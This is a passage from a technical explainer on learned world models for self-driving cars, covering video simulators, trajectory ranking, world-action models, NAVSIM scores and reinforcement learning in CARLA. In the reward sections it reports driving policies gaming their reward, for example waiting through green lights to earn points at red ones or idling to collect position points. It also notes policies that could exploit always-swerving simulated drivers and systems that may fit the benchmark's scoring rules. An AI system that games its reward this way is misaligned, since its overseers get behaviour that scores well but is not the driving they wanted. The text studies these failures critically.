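Wayve also made both models steer into oncoming traffic, something its expert drivers had not done. In the published examples, an oncoming car swerves out of the way. These examples show that the models can generate a reaction, but not how often a real driver would react in time. A policy trained in a model where other drivers always swerve could learn to rely on them doing so, which is a dangerous form of model exploitation.

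Developers can't reliably estimate the chance of an event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, by counting how often it happens in generated video. Wayve deliberately trained its models on more of the rare conditions. With GAIA-1's settings, a kind of weather that was 100 times rarer than another in the recordings would be only 10 times rarer in training. For unusual scenes, GAIA-2 also uses *classifier-free guidance*, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without a control input. Hu and colleagues note that such guidance makes video follow the text more closely but reduces its variety.

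### Consistency between cameras

If a child moves from the front camera's view into the side camera's, both videos must show the same child with matching timing. GAIA-2's transformer lets the tokens of all five cameras exchange information at each time step. The transformer also receives each camera's position, direction and lens properties. Training hides some camera views at random, so the model learns to work when one is missing.

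OmniDreams starts with a model for one camera and adds *cross-view attention*, which connects the cameras at each time step. A separate attention layer connects the time steps within each camera. Splitting attention this way takes less computation than connecting every camera and time step in one layer. With four cameras and eight time steps, full attention would compare 32 grids of tokens with one another, or 1,024 pairs. Separate layers compare 4 × 64 = 256 pairs across time and 8 × 16 = 128 across cameras, or 384 in total.

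Neither method guarantees a single consistent 3D scene, because the network learns from examples how the views fit together. The 2026 survey *World Models* describes a stricter approach that generates the scene in a 3D volume before producing each camera's view. Basant and colleagues publish a coherent four-camera example, but their detector tests used only the single-camera model.

### Drift over long videos

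Autoregressive drift also affects driving models, partly because of a mismatch between training and use. The model is usually trained with real earlier frames, so it rarely learns to continue from its own mistakes.

OmniDreams uses diffusion forcing to learn to generate frames in order, followed by a method called *Self Forcing*. During Self Forcing, the model generates a whole clip from its own previous output, as it will in use. The loss then compares the clip with real video in general, not with one particular recording:

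$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \hat{x} - \mathrm{sg}\left[\hat{x} - \left(f_\psi(\hat{x}_t,t) - f_\phi(\hat{x}_t,t)\right)\right]\right\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the generated clip, and $\hat{x}_t$ is the same clip with noise added. The network $f_\phi$ represents real video and stays fixed, while $f_\psi$ is continually trained on the model's own clips. If the generated road has become too bright, $f_\phi$ might estimate a brightness of 0.5 from the noisy clip, as in real video, while $f_\psi$ estimates 0.6. The difference of 0.1 produces a gradient that darkens the road.

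This loss approximates the KL divergence from the generated clips to the real ones, which strongly penalises unrealistic clips but hardly penalises omitting rare events. If a child steps out in 1% of real clips and in none of the generated ones, the divergence is only ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. Yet in the original example, slowing down for the van is right whenever the chance of a child stepping out is above 1 in 430. OmniDreams is less prone to this problem than a model that must predict the child's movement itself, because its boxes normally specify where people go.

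Basant and colleagues also found that errors built up when a video ran longer than the training clips. They therefore continued training with a teacher model trained on longer clips. The table shows the Fréchet video distance (lower is better) for each part of a 20-second video.

| Training | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-clip teacher | 109 | 183 | 258 | 409 |
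| Followed by a long-clip teacher | 96 | 151 | 203 | 268 |

The longer clips helped, especially towards the end, but the score still nearly tripled over 20 seconds. Basant and colleagues say quality remains decent for minutes, although their published scores stop at 20 seconds.

Realistic frames can still be inconsistent with earlier ones. The single-camera version of OmniDreams can use only the latest 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds, along with the first frame. A hidden car may therefore look different when it reappears, even though the simulator still tracks its position.

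An explicit 3D reconstruction can give a video model a longer memory. The system stores the shape and appearance of places the cameras have seen and uses this record when those places come back into view. NVIDIA combines video generation with 3D and 4D scenes (the fourth dimension is time) in this way. A 3D record works well for buildings and a parked van, but a child behind the van may keep walking while out of view. Liu and colleagues note that many interactive models update only what is in view, so a place may be in the wrong state when the camera returns to it. They cite LiveWorld as a model that also updates what is out of view.

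### Generating video fast enough

A simulator has to produce new images after every decision by the driving policy, so 50 denoising steps per window are a serious obstacle. *Distillation* trains a faster model to imitate a slower one. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduced the number of steps in Wan, a general video model, from 48 to 6. The distilled version of OmniDreams needs two. It also stores intermediate results from recent frames, so it doesn't have to process those frames again.

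OmniDreams generates 68 frames per second for one camera on a single NVIDIA GB300 GPU, more than twice the 30 needed for real time. With four cameras, one GPU generates only 12 frames per second, while 16 GPUs generate 105 per camera. Waymo (2026) also has a more efficient variant of its world model for longer scenes.

Some of this speed comes from a smaller decoder, which reduces image quality. The decoder takes 6 of the 118 milliseconds needed for each group of single-camera frames, but it raises the Fréchet video distance from 24.8 to 45.4. The vehicle detection score falls less, from 0.40 to 0.38. This smaller drop is encouraging for testing a driving policy, though the detector may not react to image errors as the policy would.

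Despite its high frame rate, the four-camera version does not let the car react at every frame, because it generates 16 frames, or 533 milliseconds of video, at a time. The simulator must fix the paths of the ego vehicle and all other road users for that period before it requests the images. If a child appears in the first frame, the policy cannot brake until the next group, by which time a car travelling at 10 metres per second has covered 5.3 metres. Basant and colleagues therefore limited policies to one new plan every 533 milliseconds in this simulator, compared with every 100 milliseconds in the usual test. They hope to generate one frame at a time in future.

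### General video or driving video

Wayve trained the GAIA-1 and GAIA-2 video generators on its own driving recordings, with some use of general networks such as DINO. OmniDreams started from Cosmos-Predict 2.5, NVIDIA's general video model, and was then trained on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Its final version has only 2 billion parameters.

General video can teach a model about things rarely found in driving data, such as unusual animals or a mattress on a car roof. The amount of such data is growing quickly. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a newer model, Cosmos 3, on 400 million real and synthetic videos, along with images, sound, text and records of actions. A model still needs driving data to learn how a car's cameras move and how traffic behaves. For example, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had been trained on little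 video from the side and telephoto cameras that OmniDreams uses, so Basant and colleagues trained it on these views before connecting the cameras.

OmniDreams does not compare its model with an otherwise identical one trained only on driving video, so its results don't show how much the general training helped. A model can also draw an object correctly but make it behave incorrectly. When an unusual object was inserted into the first frame, the standard model often produced artefacts because the simulator's drawing contained no box for it. A variant trained with some moving boxes missing learned to infer movement from the images. The published examples look plausible, but a real animal might move differently when a car approaches.

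### Generation or reconstruction

Many driving simulators reconstruct a recorded scene instead of generating a new one. *Gaussian splatting* represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent blobs in 3D. An optimiser adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered images match the recording. The simulator can then render the blobs from a slightly different camera position.

Reconstruction stays close to the real place and needs much less computation than video generation, but it works poorly for anything the original cameras did not capture. If the recorded car drove straight on and the policy turns right, the reconstruction may have no usable view of the side street. NVIDIA notes in the same example that a generative model can produce one. The generated street will look realistic but may not match the real one, so it is acceptable for testing how a policy handles side streets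 in general, but not for deciding whether this particular turn is safe.

Basant and colleagues compared OmniDreams with NuRec, NVIDIA's simulator based on Gaussian splatting. They collected the paths that driving policies took in each simulator, then rendered every path in both. The two produced video of similar quality close to the original recording, but further away NuRec's quality fell sharply while OmniDreams' remained much more stable. Pedestrians, who are difficult to reconstruct because their bodies change shape as they move, also walked more naturally in OmniDreams.

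They then ran four policies on 501 scenes in each simulator. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by their combined rate of collisions and road departures. This is useful evidence, but three of the four policies were the same driving model with one, two or four cameras, and the other was built from OmniDreams itself. The test counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec is most reliable. It therefore does not show that OmniDreams ranks policies correctly further away, where a generative simulator would be most useful.

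The two approaches can work together. Basant and colleagues trained another version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images, starting from the flawed image instead of pure noise. The reconstruction provides the layout, and the video model removes blur, ghosting and stray shapes. Their examples look much cleaner, but the team reports no test of whether the repair preserves small details. For example, a blurred child beside the van could look much like the artefacts the model has learned to remove, so the repair might erase the child.

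## Choosing a trajectory with predicted futures

A driving policy usually outputs a *trajectory*, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Some systems choose it by generating a video for each candidate trajectory and scoring the videos. Others predict a much smaller summary of each future and use it to rank the candidates. Many recent systems use one network trained to predict future video and the car's trajectory together, and don't compare candidates.

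### One video per candidate

Wang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced Drive-WM in *Driving into the Future* to correct a weakness of planners trained to imitate expert drivers. When the researchers moved a car 0.5 metres to the right of its lane's centre, one such planner proposed unreasonable trajectories. Drive-WM checks the planner's proposals before the car follows one.

Suppose the planner proposes two trajectories, one that passes the parked van at full speed and one that slows down. For each, a diffusion model generates what the car's six cameras would record along the way. An object detector and a network that recognises road layout process the generated images as if they were real. The *object reward* is higher when the car keeps its distance from other road users, and the *map reward* is higher when it stays away from the kerb and follows the lane's centreline. Drive-WM multiplies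 the two rewards and picks the trajectory with the higher product.

The planner can then propose new trajectories from the generated images, building a tree. Drive-WM selects the best candidate at each stage before it predicts further ahead. MuZero's tree search is more flexible because it can lower the estimated value of an early action when later steps turn out badly.

Wang and colleagues generate full images because some hazards, such as spray from a sprinkler or a damaged road surface, can't be represented well by a detector's bounding boxes or a map. They suggest that a general vision-language model such as GPT-4V could judge these hazards.

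For the van, the generator must show a child if one is there, and the detector must then find the child in the generated image. Both are difficult, partly because the images are only 384 by 192 pixels, so a pedestrian 40 pixels tall in the original recording is about 10 pixels tall in them. The training data is also limited to 700 videos of about 20 seconds each, less than four hours in total. Each video shows only the outcome of the trajectory the driver chose. As with GAIA-2, this could lead the model to generate a clear road whenever a candidate trajectory maintains speed.

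### A bird's-eye future for each candidate

In *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion models of camera images are too slow for choosing a trajectory. Their system, WoTE, instead predicts the scene in bird's-eye view (BEV).

WoTE starts with a set of typical trajectories, found by grouping the human trajectories in its training data, and adjusts each one to the current scene. It also uses camera and LiDAR (laser scanner) data to compute a small grid, for example 8 × 8 cells, with a vector in each cell. A transformer takes these 64 vectors and one more for the trajectory, and predicts the grid at the next moment. Repeating this gives later grids. Each step takes a single pass because no denoising is necessary, and WoTE processes all the candidate trajectories in parallel.

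A reward network then uses the current and future grids to predict several numbers between 0 and 1. One measures similarity to human driving ($r_{\text{im}}$). The others predict whether the car avoids collisions (NC), stays on the drivable area (DAC), keeps a safe time to collision (TTC), drives comfortably (C) and makes progress (EP). WoTE chooses the trajectory with the highest

$$w_1 \ln r_{\text{im}} + w_2 \ln r_{\text{NC}} + w_3 \ln r_{\text{DAC}} + w_4 \ln\left(5r_{\text{TTC}} + 2r_{\text{C}} + 5r_{\text{EP}}\right),$$

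where the weights $w_i$ are settings chosen by the designers. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the whole sum. This appears to be a slip, since the paper selects the trajectory with the highest reward.)

The main difficulty is training, because a recording contains only one future and WoTE needs one for every candidate trajectory. Li and colleagues therefore run each candidate through nuPlan, a bird's-eye-view traffic simulator, which supplies a labelled map of what follows and a rule-based score. If the recorded driver slowed down for a van, WoTE can still learn what the simulator predicts for a car that kept its speed. Because the simulator runs every candidate in the same scene, WoTE is much less likely to learn to predict a clear road just because a candidate keeps its speed. However, its predictions about other road users can't be more realistic than the simulator's.

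The labelled maps have a separate class for pedestrians, so the training loss directly includes errors in predicting them. In an image loss, a distant pedestrian accounts for only a few pixels, like the ball in Pong.

World4Drive also plans with a compact predicted future, but without manual labels of objects and roads. Guan and colleagues say its latent states are organised around the driver's possible intentions, such as turning or going straight.

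### Prediction only during training

LAW, another system from 2025, also predicts a latent future, but it uses the prediction as a training signal and not to compare candidates. Its network learns to predict the features it will compute from the next camera frame, much as NE-Dreamer does in games. This training pushes the network to keep information about how the scene will change.

*LMGenDrive* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with full video. A language model takes camera images and a driving instruction as input, and its output feeds both a trajectory predictor and a video generator. Training the generator also trains the language model to represent how the scene will develop. LMGenDrive runs without the generator during driving to save time. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats this kind of supervision as a separate role for driving world models, alongside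 simulating scenes and providing a state for planning.

### World-action models

A *world-action model* is one network trained to predict both future video and the vehicle's own trajectory. It learns a different quantity from the models that rank candidates. Let $H$ be the history of observations, $a$ the car's next actions and $z$ the future video in compressed form. A model that ranks candidates needs

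$$p(z \mid H, a),$$

the probable future for any action, including bad ones. A world-action model learns the combination of future and action that appears in recordings of human driving, for example as

$$p(z, a \mid H) = p(z \mid H)\; p(a \mid z, H).$$

This kind of model first predicts what a human driver would probably see next, then works out the movement that leads there. Like Mirror in Minecraft, it doesn't have to predict the results of actions that no competent driver would take. It also doesn't estimate what would happen if the car ignored the van, so it has no explicit check on its own plan.

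*DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this order. It adapts Wan, a general video generator with 5 billion parameters, so that the same transformer generates the next four seconds of video and then the trajectory. A separate vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, left unchanged, writes a short text about the current situation, such as advice to yield. With this guidance, the planned trajectory's average distance from the human one over four seconds fell from 0.92 to 0.83 metres.

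DriveWAM also has a method for retaining older observations, which matters if a child disappeared behind the van some time ago. Storing every token works but takes more and more space, so DriveWAM keeps the tokens that receive the most attention and are least like the others. A moving car is therefore more likely to stay in memory than another patch of road. With a small fixed memory, this method gave an average error of 0.89 metres, compared with 1.40 for deleting the oldest tokens and 0.83 for keeping everything.

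Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-World VLA*, object to generating the whole video before choosing the car's positions. If the car brakes slightly after half a second, a video generated without that braking is out of date by the third second. Their model instead generates the frame half a second ahead, then the car's position at that moment, then the next frame, and so on until it has eight of each. Every new frame can depend on the positions already chosen.

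Epona, an earlier world-action model, shares one transformer between two separate diffusion networks, one for the next frame and one for the trajectory. DriveLaW connects the two tasks more closely. *ReWorld* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains DriveLaW's design and builds on it. DriveLaW's video model, with 2 billion parameters, starts to generate the future from pure noise but stops after a single pass, without finishing the video. A network with 133 million parameters then uses the video model's internal features from that pass to produce the trajectory in five denoising steps.

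The model's internal features may contain information about the future even this early, because the model has already processed the recent past. Its prediction from pure noise is at best an average of the possible outcomes, as in the example of the child on the left or right of the van, but the features can contain more than the output does.

ReWorld keeps DriveLaW's design but changes its training. One extra loss makes a middle layer of the video model predict the future directly, and another makes the trajectory network retain information from the video features. Xia and colleagues also generate 64 candidate trajectories for each training scene and score them with a rule-based simulator. Among those that score badly, they find the one closest to the human's trajectory and train the network to move away from it. This teaches the network to distinguish passing the van safely from passing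 it slightly too close, an error that imitation alone hardly penalises.

### What NAVSIM measures

Researchers compare most of these systems on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving, with about 103,000 scenes for training and 12,000 for testing. The policy receives the sensor data for one moment and outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along it and computes the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score:

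$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

These are the same five terms that WoTE predicts. NC counts only collisions that are the car's fault. The first two terms multiply the rest of the score, so a policy that causes a collision or leaves the road can lose all its points for that scene.

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by a driving research group that helped create NAVSIM, shows why this is better than measuring the distance from a recorded trajectory. In its example, a human drove at 100 km/h. A car that stays in the lane at 70 km/h falls 8.33 metres further behind every second, so its average distance from the recording over four seconds is 18.75 metres. A car that matches the human's speed but swerves 1.8 metres off the road has an average distance of 0.90 metres. A simplified version of the PDM score gives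 the slower car 0.70 and the swerving car 0. Under the full formula, if the slower car got 0.7 for progress and full marks for the rest, it would score (3.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.875.

The score is still a poor guide to rare dangers. If slowing down for the parked van earns 0.6 for progress and full marks on everything else, it scores 10/12, or 0.83. Keeping speed scores 1 if nobody steps out and 0 if the car hits a child, so it has the higher average score unless the chance of a child stepping out is above 1 in 6. With the rewards in the original example, slowing down was the better choice whenever that chance was above 1 in 430. Without the imitation term, and with equal weights, WoTE's formula is the logarithm of the PDM score plus a constant, so it makes the same trade-off unless its designers give collisions a much larger weight.

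In NAVSIM, the policy plans once and receives no observations of the result, so the benchmark isn't closed-loop in the sense used here, although many papers call it that. Liu and colleagues do so, and Xia and colleagues call it "non-reactive closed-loop". The other road users also repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so if the car pulls out in front of a cyclist, the cyclist rides on as before. A model that correctly predicts that the cyclist would brake gets no credit and may lose points. Guan and colleagues list NAVSIM separately from reactive closed-loop tests for this reason.

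A later version adds some tests of recovery. Before the test starts, Gaussian splatting is used to render images from other positions and speeds, and the score gives more weight to the ones the policy is likely to reach. The policy's decisions still don't produce new images.

### The scores

The table shows PDM scores, which range from 0 to 100. The scores for older systems come from comparisons by Xia and colleagues and Shi and colleagues. A dash marks a model size that those comparisons don't give. DiffusionDrive, which generates trajectories by diffusion, and AutoVLA, a vision-language model that outputs driving actions, don't predict future scenes.

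| System | Role of the predicted future | Sensors | Parameters | Video generated while driving? | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW (2025) | Training signal | One camera | – | No | 84.6 |
| Epona (2025) | Learned with the trajectory | One camera | – | Not needed for the plan | 86.2 |
| DiffusionDrive (2025) | None | Cameras and LiDAR | – | No | 88.1 |
| WoTE (2025) | Ranks candidates | Cameras and LiDAR | – | No, only small grids | 88.3 |
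| AutoVLA (2025) | None | Several cameras | – | No | 89.1 |
| DriveLaW (2026) | Features for the trajectory | Camera only | 2 billion + 133 million | No, one pass | 89.1 |
| Uni-World VLA (2026) | Alternates with the trajectory | One camera | About 1.3 billion | Yes, eight frames | 89.4 |
| DriveWAM (2026) | Comes before the trajectory | One camera | 5 billion + 8 billion | Partly, three denoising steps | 90.1 |
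| ReWorld (2026) | Features for the trajectory | Camera only | 2 billion + 133 million | No, one pass | 90.4 |
| Human driver | | | | | 94.8 |

The best systems use predicted futures, but their lead is small. AutoVLA is 1.3 points behind ReWorld, and WoTE is 0.2 points ahead of DiffusionDrive, which uses the same kinds of sensor. Other design choices matter as much. The score of DriveVLA-W0, which adds future prediction to a vision-language model, rose from 88.4 to 90.2 when its developers trained it with a set of typical trajectories like WoTE's.

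A planner could score higher than the human drivers. They got full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, and nearly all the points they lost were for progress, where they averaged 87.5. A test that replays traffic also favors human drivers, because the recorded road users were responding to the human's driving.

Some systems also learned from the benchmark's scoring rules. WoTE's reward network trains on the same five criteria, and ReWorld uses the PDM score to find its bad examples. Part of their advantage may therefore come from fitting the benchmark better rather than from better predictions.

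### Does it help to see the future while driving?

Predicting the future could help a policy during training, by teaching it useful features, or while driving, by showing it what is about to happen. An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the loss, can help to tell these apart. Liu and colleagues tested Uni-World VLA this way:

| Version | PDM score |
|---|---|
| No pretrained weights, no future frames | 82.1 |
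| Pretrained weights, no future frames | 88.2 |
| Pretrained weights and future frames | 89.2 |
| The same, with estimated depth as an extra input | 89.4 |

Future frames added one point, compared with six for the pretrained weights. Those weights came from an earlier driving model that had learned to predict future frames, so even the version without future frames had probably benefited from prediction. Removing the frames took away both the training signal and the view of the future, so the experiment doesn't show which of them produced the one-point gain.

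The model's score depended more on how it generated future frames than on whether it generated them. Without future frames, it scored 88.2. It scored 86.1 when it generated a frame every 0.1 seconds for the first second, alternating frames with positions, and 85.7 when it predicted an overlapping one-second trajectory after each frame. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch with the benchmark, which uses one position every half second, and to conflicting training signals from the overlapping trajectories.

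Shi and colleagues' ablation gives stronger evidence that video prediction helps as a training signal. They trained DriveWAM on 100,000 clips and measured the average distance between its planned trajectory and the human driver's over four seconds. With a pretrained video model and a loss on its video predictions, the error was 0.83 metres. Without the video loss, the error rose to 1.23 metres, worse than when the model was trained from scratch with the video loss (1.10 metres). Learning only from trajectories apparently made the model lose much of what it had learned in pretraining about how scenes change.

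Foresight may still help, since DriveWAM's trajectory depends on the future it generates, and a model trained without the video loss can't generate a good one. The results are also measured by open-loop distance, which can be misleading, as in KE:SAI's example. Neither ablation runs the cleaner experiment of training one model with video prediction and then testing it with and without the generated future.

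The finished systems suggest that planning doesn't require a fully denoised video. DriveWAM stops denoising when its future frames are still 60% noise, and ReWorld has the highest score in the table after a single pass. Better-looking video doesn't necessarily help either. ReWorld improved the Fréchet video distance from DriveLaW's 81.3 to 61.9, but most of that gain came from a sampling technique that isn't used in planning. Without that technique, the distance was 78.9.

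The main evidence that predicted futures help in choosing a trajectory comes from WoTE. Li and colleagues report that including future states was essential to improving their trajectory scoring. The evidence that prediction helps as a training signal is currently stronger. Similarly, Hamrick and colleagues found that most of MuZero's benefit from planning came during training.

*PlanWAM* (2026) argues that most researchers have focused on predicting future features more accurately and paid less attention to which features a planner needs. It therefore trains its latent prediction of the future directly with planning objectives. This is close to the idea behind value equivalence, that a model may ignore whatever doesn't affect the decision.

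### The cost of looking ahead

Generating a video for every candidate is expensive even with a fast model. Suppose a car considers 16 trajectories, each lasting 4 seconds, at 10 frames per second. If the model needs 4 passes per frame, as Dreamer 4 does, one decision takes

$$16 \times 4 \times 10 \times 4 = 2{,}560$$

passes of a large network. MuZero used 50 simulations per move in Atari, with much smaller networks.

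The 16 videos contain 640 frames. Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames per second on one H100 GPU, so it would take about 30 seconds to generate them all. OmniDreams, which generates 68 frames per second for one camera on a newer GPU, would take more than 9 seconds. For a car that makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, Dreamer 4 would need to run about 300 times faster and OmniDreams about 94 times faster. Several GPUs could process the candidates in parallel, but a car has limited space and power for them.

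One video per candidate may also be too few, because each shows only one possible future. If a child steps out in 1% of cases, a single video will usually not show the child. The comparison can also be misleading if, by chance, the child appears only in the video for the slower trajectory. The model must generate about 300 videos per candidate to have a 95% chance of showing the child at least once, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. This raises the total to 768,000 passes.

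WoTE avoids this kind of sampling. Its reward network can directly output a collision risk of 1% if its training data contained enough similar scenes to learn that figure.

World-action models use even less computation because they produce just one plan. DriveWAM generates one frame per second instead of ten. For each plan, it needs three passes for the video, ten for the trajectory, and one run of its language model. ReWorld needs one pass of its video model and five of its small trajectory network.

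NAVSIM doesn't measure speed or size, so a system can score well on it even if it is far too slow or large for a car. AlpaSim, an open simulator from NVIDIA, renders new camera images as the car moves, so the test is closed-loop. The 2026 challenge based on it limits policies to 16 GiB of GPU memory and sets a target of ten plans per second. At two bytes per parameter, DriveWAM's two models alone would take up 26 GB.

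### A small policy that beat much larger ones

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a policy with 68 million parameters that its developers trained in under a day on eight H100 GPUs. In November 2026, the policy finished ahead of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters, almost 150 times as many as KE:SAI's policy, and it produces written reasoning along with its trajectory. NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving, compared with about 1,800 for KE:SAI's policy.

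The KE:SAI policy receives the current image from the front camera, the image from one second earlier and the car's speed. It can also receive up to three points on the intended route. In training, the network first learns to recognise roads and objects, then to plan by imitating human drivers, and finally to follow the route points.

This order prevents two shortcuts. Recorded cars mostly keep their speed, so a network given the car's speed from the start can do well by keeping that speed, but then brakes too late when something is in the way. A network given route points can steer towards them, which is easier than interpreting the image. Even in the last stage, KE:SAI removes each of the three points 91% of the time, so about three quarters of the examples (0.91³) have none.

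None of these stages includes a world model. The policy predicts its own trajectory, but not future images, latent states or the results of different actions. A diffusion network generates the trajectory and can represent several possible routes at a fork instead of averaging them. The earlier camera image shows how things have been moving, which may provide some of the information that a prediction of the next second would.

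The result shows that a policy can drive well in this simulator without predicting the future, and that careful training can make up for a large disadvantage in size and data. Alpamayo isn't a world-action model either, so the result doesn't show that predicting the future is useless. DriveWAM has also beaten Alpamayo 1.5, in an open-loop test on 1,000 selected clips. Its average error over four seconds was 0.83 metres, against 1.44 for Alpamayo 1.5. The two results don't establish whether DriveWAM or KE:SAI's policy drives better.

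KE:SAI's policy may have had an advantage in AlpaSim because its training data included about seven hours of the simulator's own training scenes. KE:SAI also co-organises the AlpaSim challenge with NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organisers extended one deadline after concerns about the timing of KE:SAI's release, so that other teams could build on it. The comparison also omits a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, described in Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

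KE:SAI has published the policy's code, data and training recipe. Other researchers could therefore add a loss for predicting the next second of driving, keep everything else the same, and run both versions in AlpaSim.

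## Training a driving policy inside a learned world

A policy that only imitates recorded drivers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Training inside a learned world model can provide that practice without endangering anyone, but driving lacks several things that DreamerV3 could rely on in games.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose an imitating policy makes ten decisions per second and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong while the car is where a human driver would have put it. If it recovers from every mistake at once, it makes one wrong decision in 100 seconds on average. Now suppose that the first mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings don't cover, and that every later decision is wrong too. The expected number of wrong decisions in 100 seconds is then

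$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^t\right) \approx 368.$$

More recordings of good driving help little, because competent drivers rarely get into the positions the policy has to recover from. Accidents are rarer still. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) point out in *Learning to drive from a world on rails* that human drivers cover hundreds of thousands of miles before they see a traffic incident.

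### The reward problem

An Atari game gives a reward, restarts harmlessly after a failure and runs fast enough for MuZero to play 20 billion frames. Driving on real roads has none of these advantages. Simulated driving can also be slow, and in the newer version of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, a reset can take up to a minute.

Someone also has to write the reward, and a policy may learn to earn it without driving well. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) studied a popular reward for CARLA that adds up points for having the right speed, position and orientation. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns points the whole time. Lights in CARLA have long red phases and short green ones, and some policies learned to wait through the green phase for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed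 down as they approached green lights.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward based on progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T.$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in this step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 if the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A collision ends the episode and sets $T$ to 1. The car gets points only for progress, up to 100 for the whole route, so it gets none while waiting at a light. A collision reduces its total only by the points for the rest of the route, plus one. Ignoring discounting, hitting a child reduces the total by 101 points at the start of the route and by 3 points when 2% of it remains.

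The new reward gives less guidance at each step, and it led to worse driving when training batches were small. With 256 samples per batch, the policy had a driving score of 21 out of 100, against 34 with the older reward. With 1,024 samples, the new reward gave 38 and the older one 2, because the policy trained on the older reward got stuck collecting points for position and orientation while hardly driving. After 300 million steps of experience, the policy trained on the new reward scored 64. Training used PPO, the model-free method that DreamerV3 had beaten on games.

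### Dreamer in a driving simulator

Think2Drive applies DreamerV3's method to CARLA. Its planner receives the true positions of other road users instead of camera images and trains on imagined latent states. According to the survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), Think2Drive reached expert level in the newer version of CARLA after three days on a single A6000 GPU.

Jaeger and colleagues got a very different result when they rebuilt Think2Drive from its published description. On 36 routes of one to two kilometres, the rebuilt version scored about 7 points, 57 fewer than their own model-free policy. It may lack something that made the original work. Still, the model-free policy collected its 300 million steps in a week on one server with eight GPUs, which weakens the case for a learned model wherever a simulator can supply that much experience.

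*InDRiVE* (2025) first trains the world model without any task reward, sending the car to situations where the model's latent predictions disagree. Before any training on the task, the resulting policy completed 75% of attempts on a straight route and 65% on a route with two turns, in a town absent from training. The best of the other exploration methods completed 63% and 49%. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) combines a similar latent model with off-policy learning, which can reuse experience from older versions of the policy.

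### A world on rails

Chen and colleagues had earlier avoided most of the modelling by assuming that the world runs "on rails", so that nothing the car does affects anyone else. Recorded traffic then serves as the model of the world, and only the car's own motion has to be learned. They learned it by fitting a simple bicycle model to 2,400 frames of random driving.

This assumption makes it possible to calculate values in a table. Let $e$ be the state of the car, $w_t$ the recorded state of everything else, and $f$ the learned model of the car's motion. The calculation starts at the end of the recording and works backwards:

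$$V_t(e) = \max_a\left[r(e, w_t, a) + \gamma V_{t+1}(f(e,a))\right].$$

The table covers 96 × 96 positions, four speeds and five orientations, or 184,320 states at each moment. A single recording of a child stepping out therefore yields values for each of the four speeds, including speeds at which the car would have hit the child. A second network then uses these values to learn which of 28 actions to choose based on camera images.

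The reward again needed correcting. The car earned 5 points for braking near a red light or another road user, but Chen and colleagues stopped this bonus from accumulating, so that the car wouldn't seek out places to brake.

The policy scored 31 on CARLA's public leaderboard with one million frames. The previous best, a model-free system, had scored 25 with 40 million. Chen and colleagues also trained the original Dreamer on their recordings. It completed 37% of straight routes in the training town and no routes with a turn, although it had access to the true positions of other road users. The team suspects that the recordings contained too few turns. Dreamer also couldn't collect new driving data to correct its model, as it could when learning a game.

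### Reinforcement learning on NAVSIM

Recent systems start from a policy that already imitates human drivers, then improve it with reinforcement learning. Two of them, WorldRFT and DreamerAD, use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which needs no value network. For one scene, the policy proposes a group of trajectories, and each gets an advantage relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

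Suppose one of eight trajectories hits something and gets a reward of −1, while the others get 0. The colliding trajectory has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38 each. If none of the eight collides, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. For example, the policy can't learn to slow down for the van from a recording in which nobody steps out from behind it.

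*WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward, giving −1 if the car's outline overlaps another road user's and 0 otherwise. Its world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the planned trajectory. As in LAW, this prediction shapes the features that the policy uses, but the reward is computed from the outlines rather than from an imagined future. A penalty keeps the policy close to its pretrained version.

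On nuScenes, an open-loop benchmark, reinforcement learning reduced WorldRFT's collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05%, while its average distance from the human trajectory rose from 0.47 to 0.48 metres. On NAVSIM, reinforcement learning raised WorldRFT's PDM score from 87.0 to 87.8. LAW scored 84.6, so WorldRFT had most of its lead before reinforcement learning.

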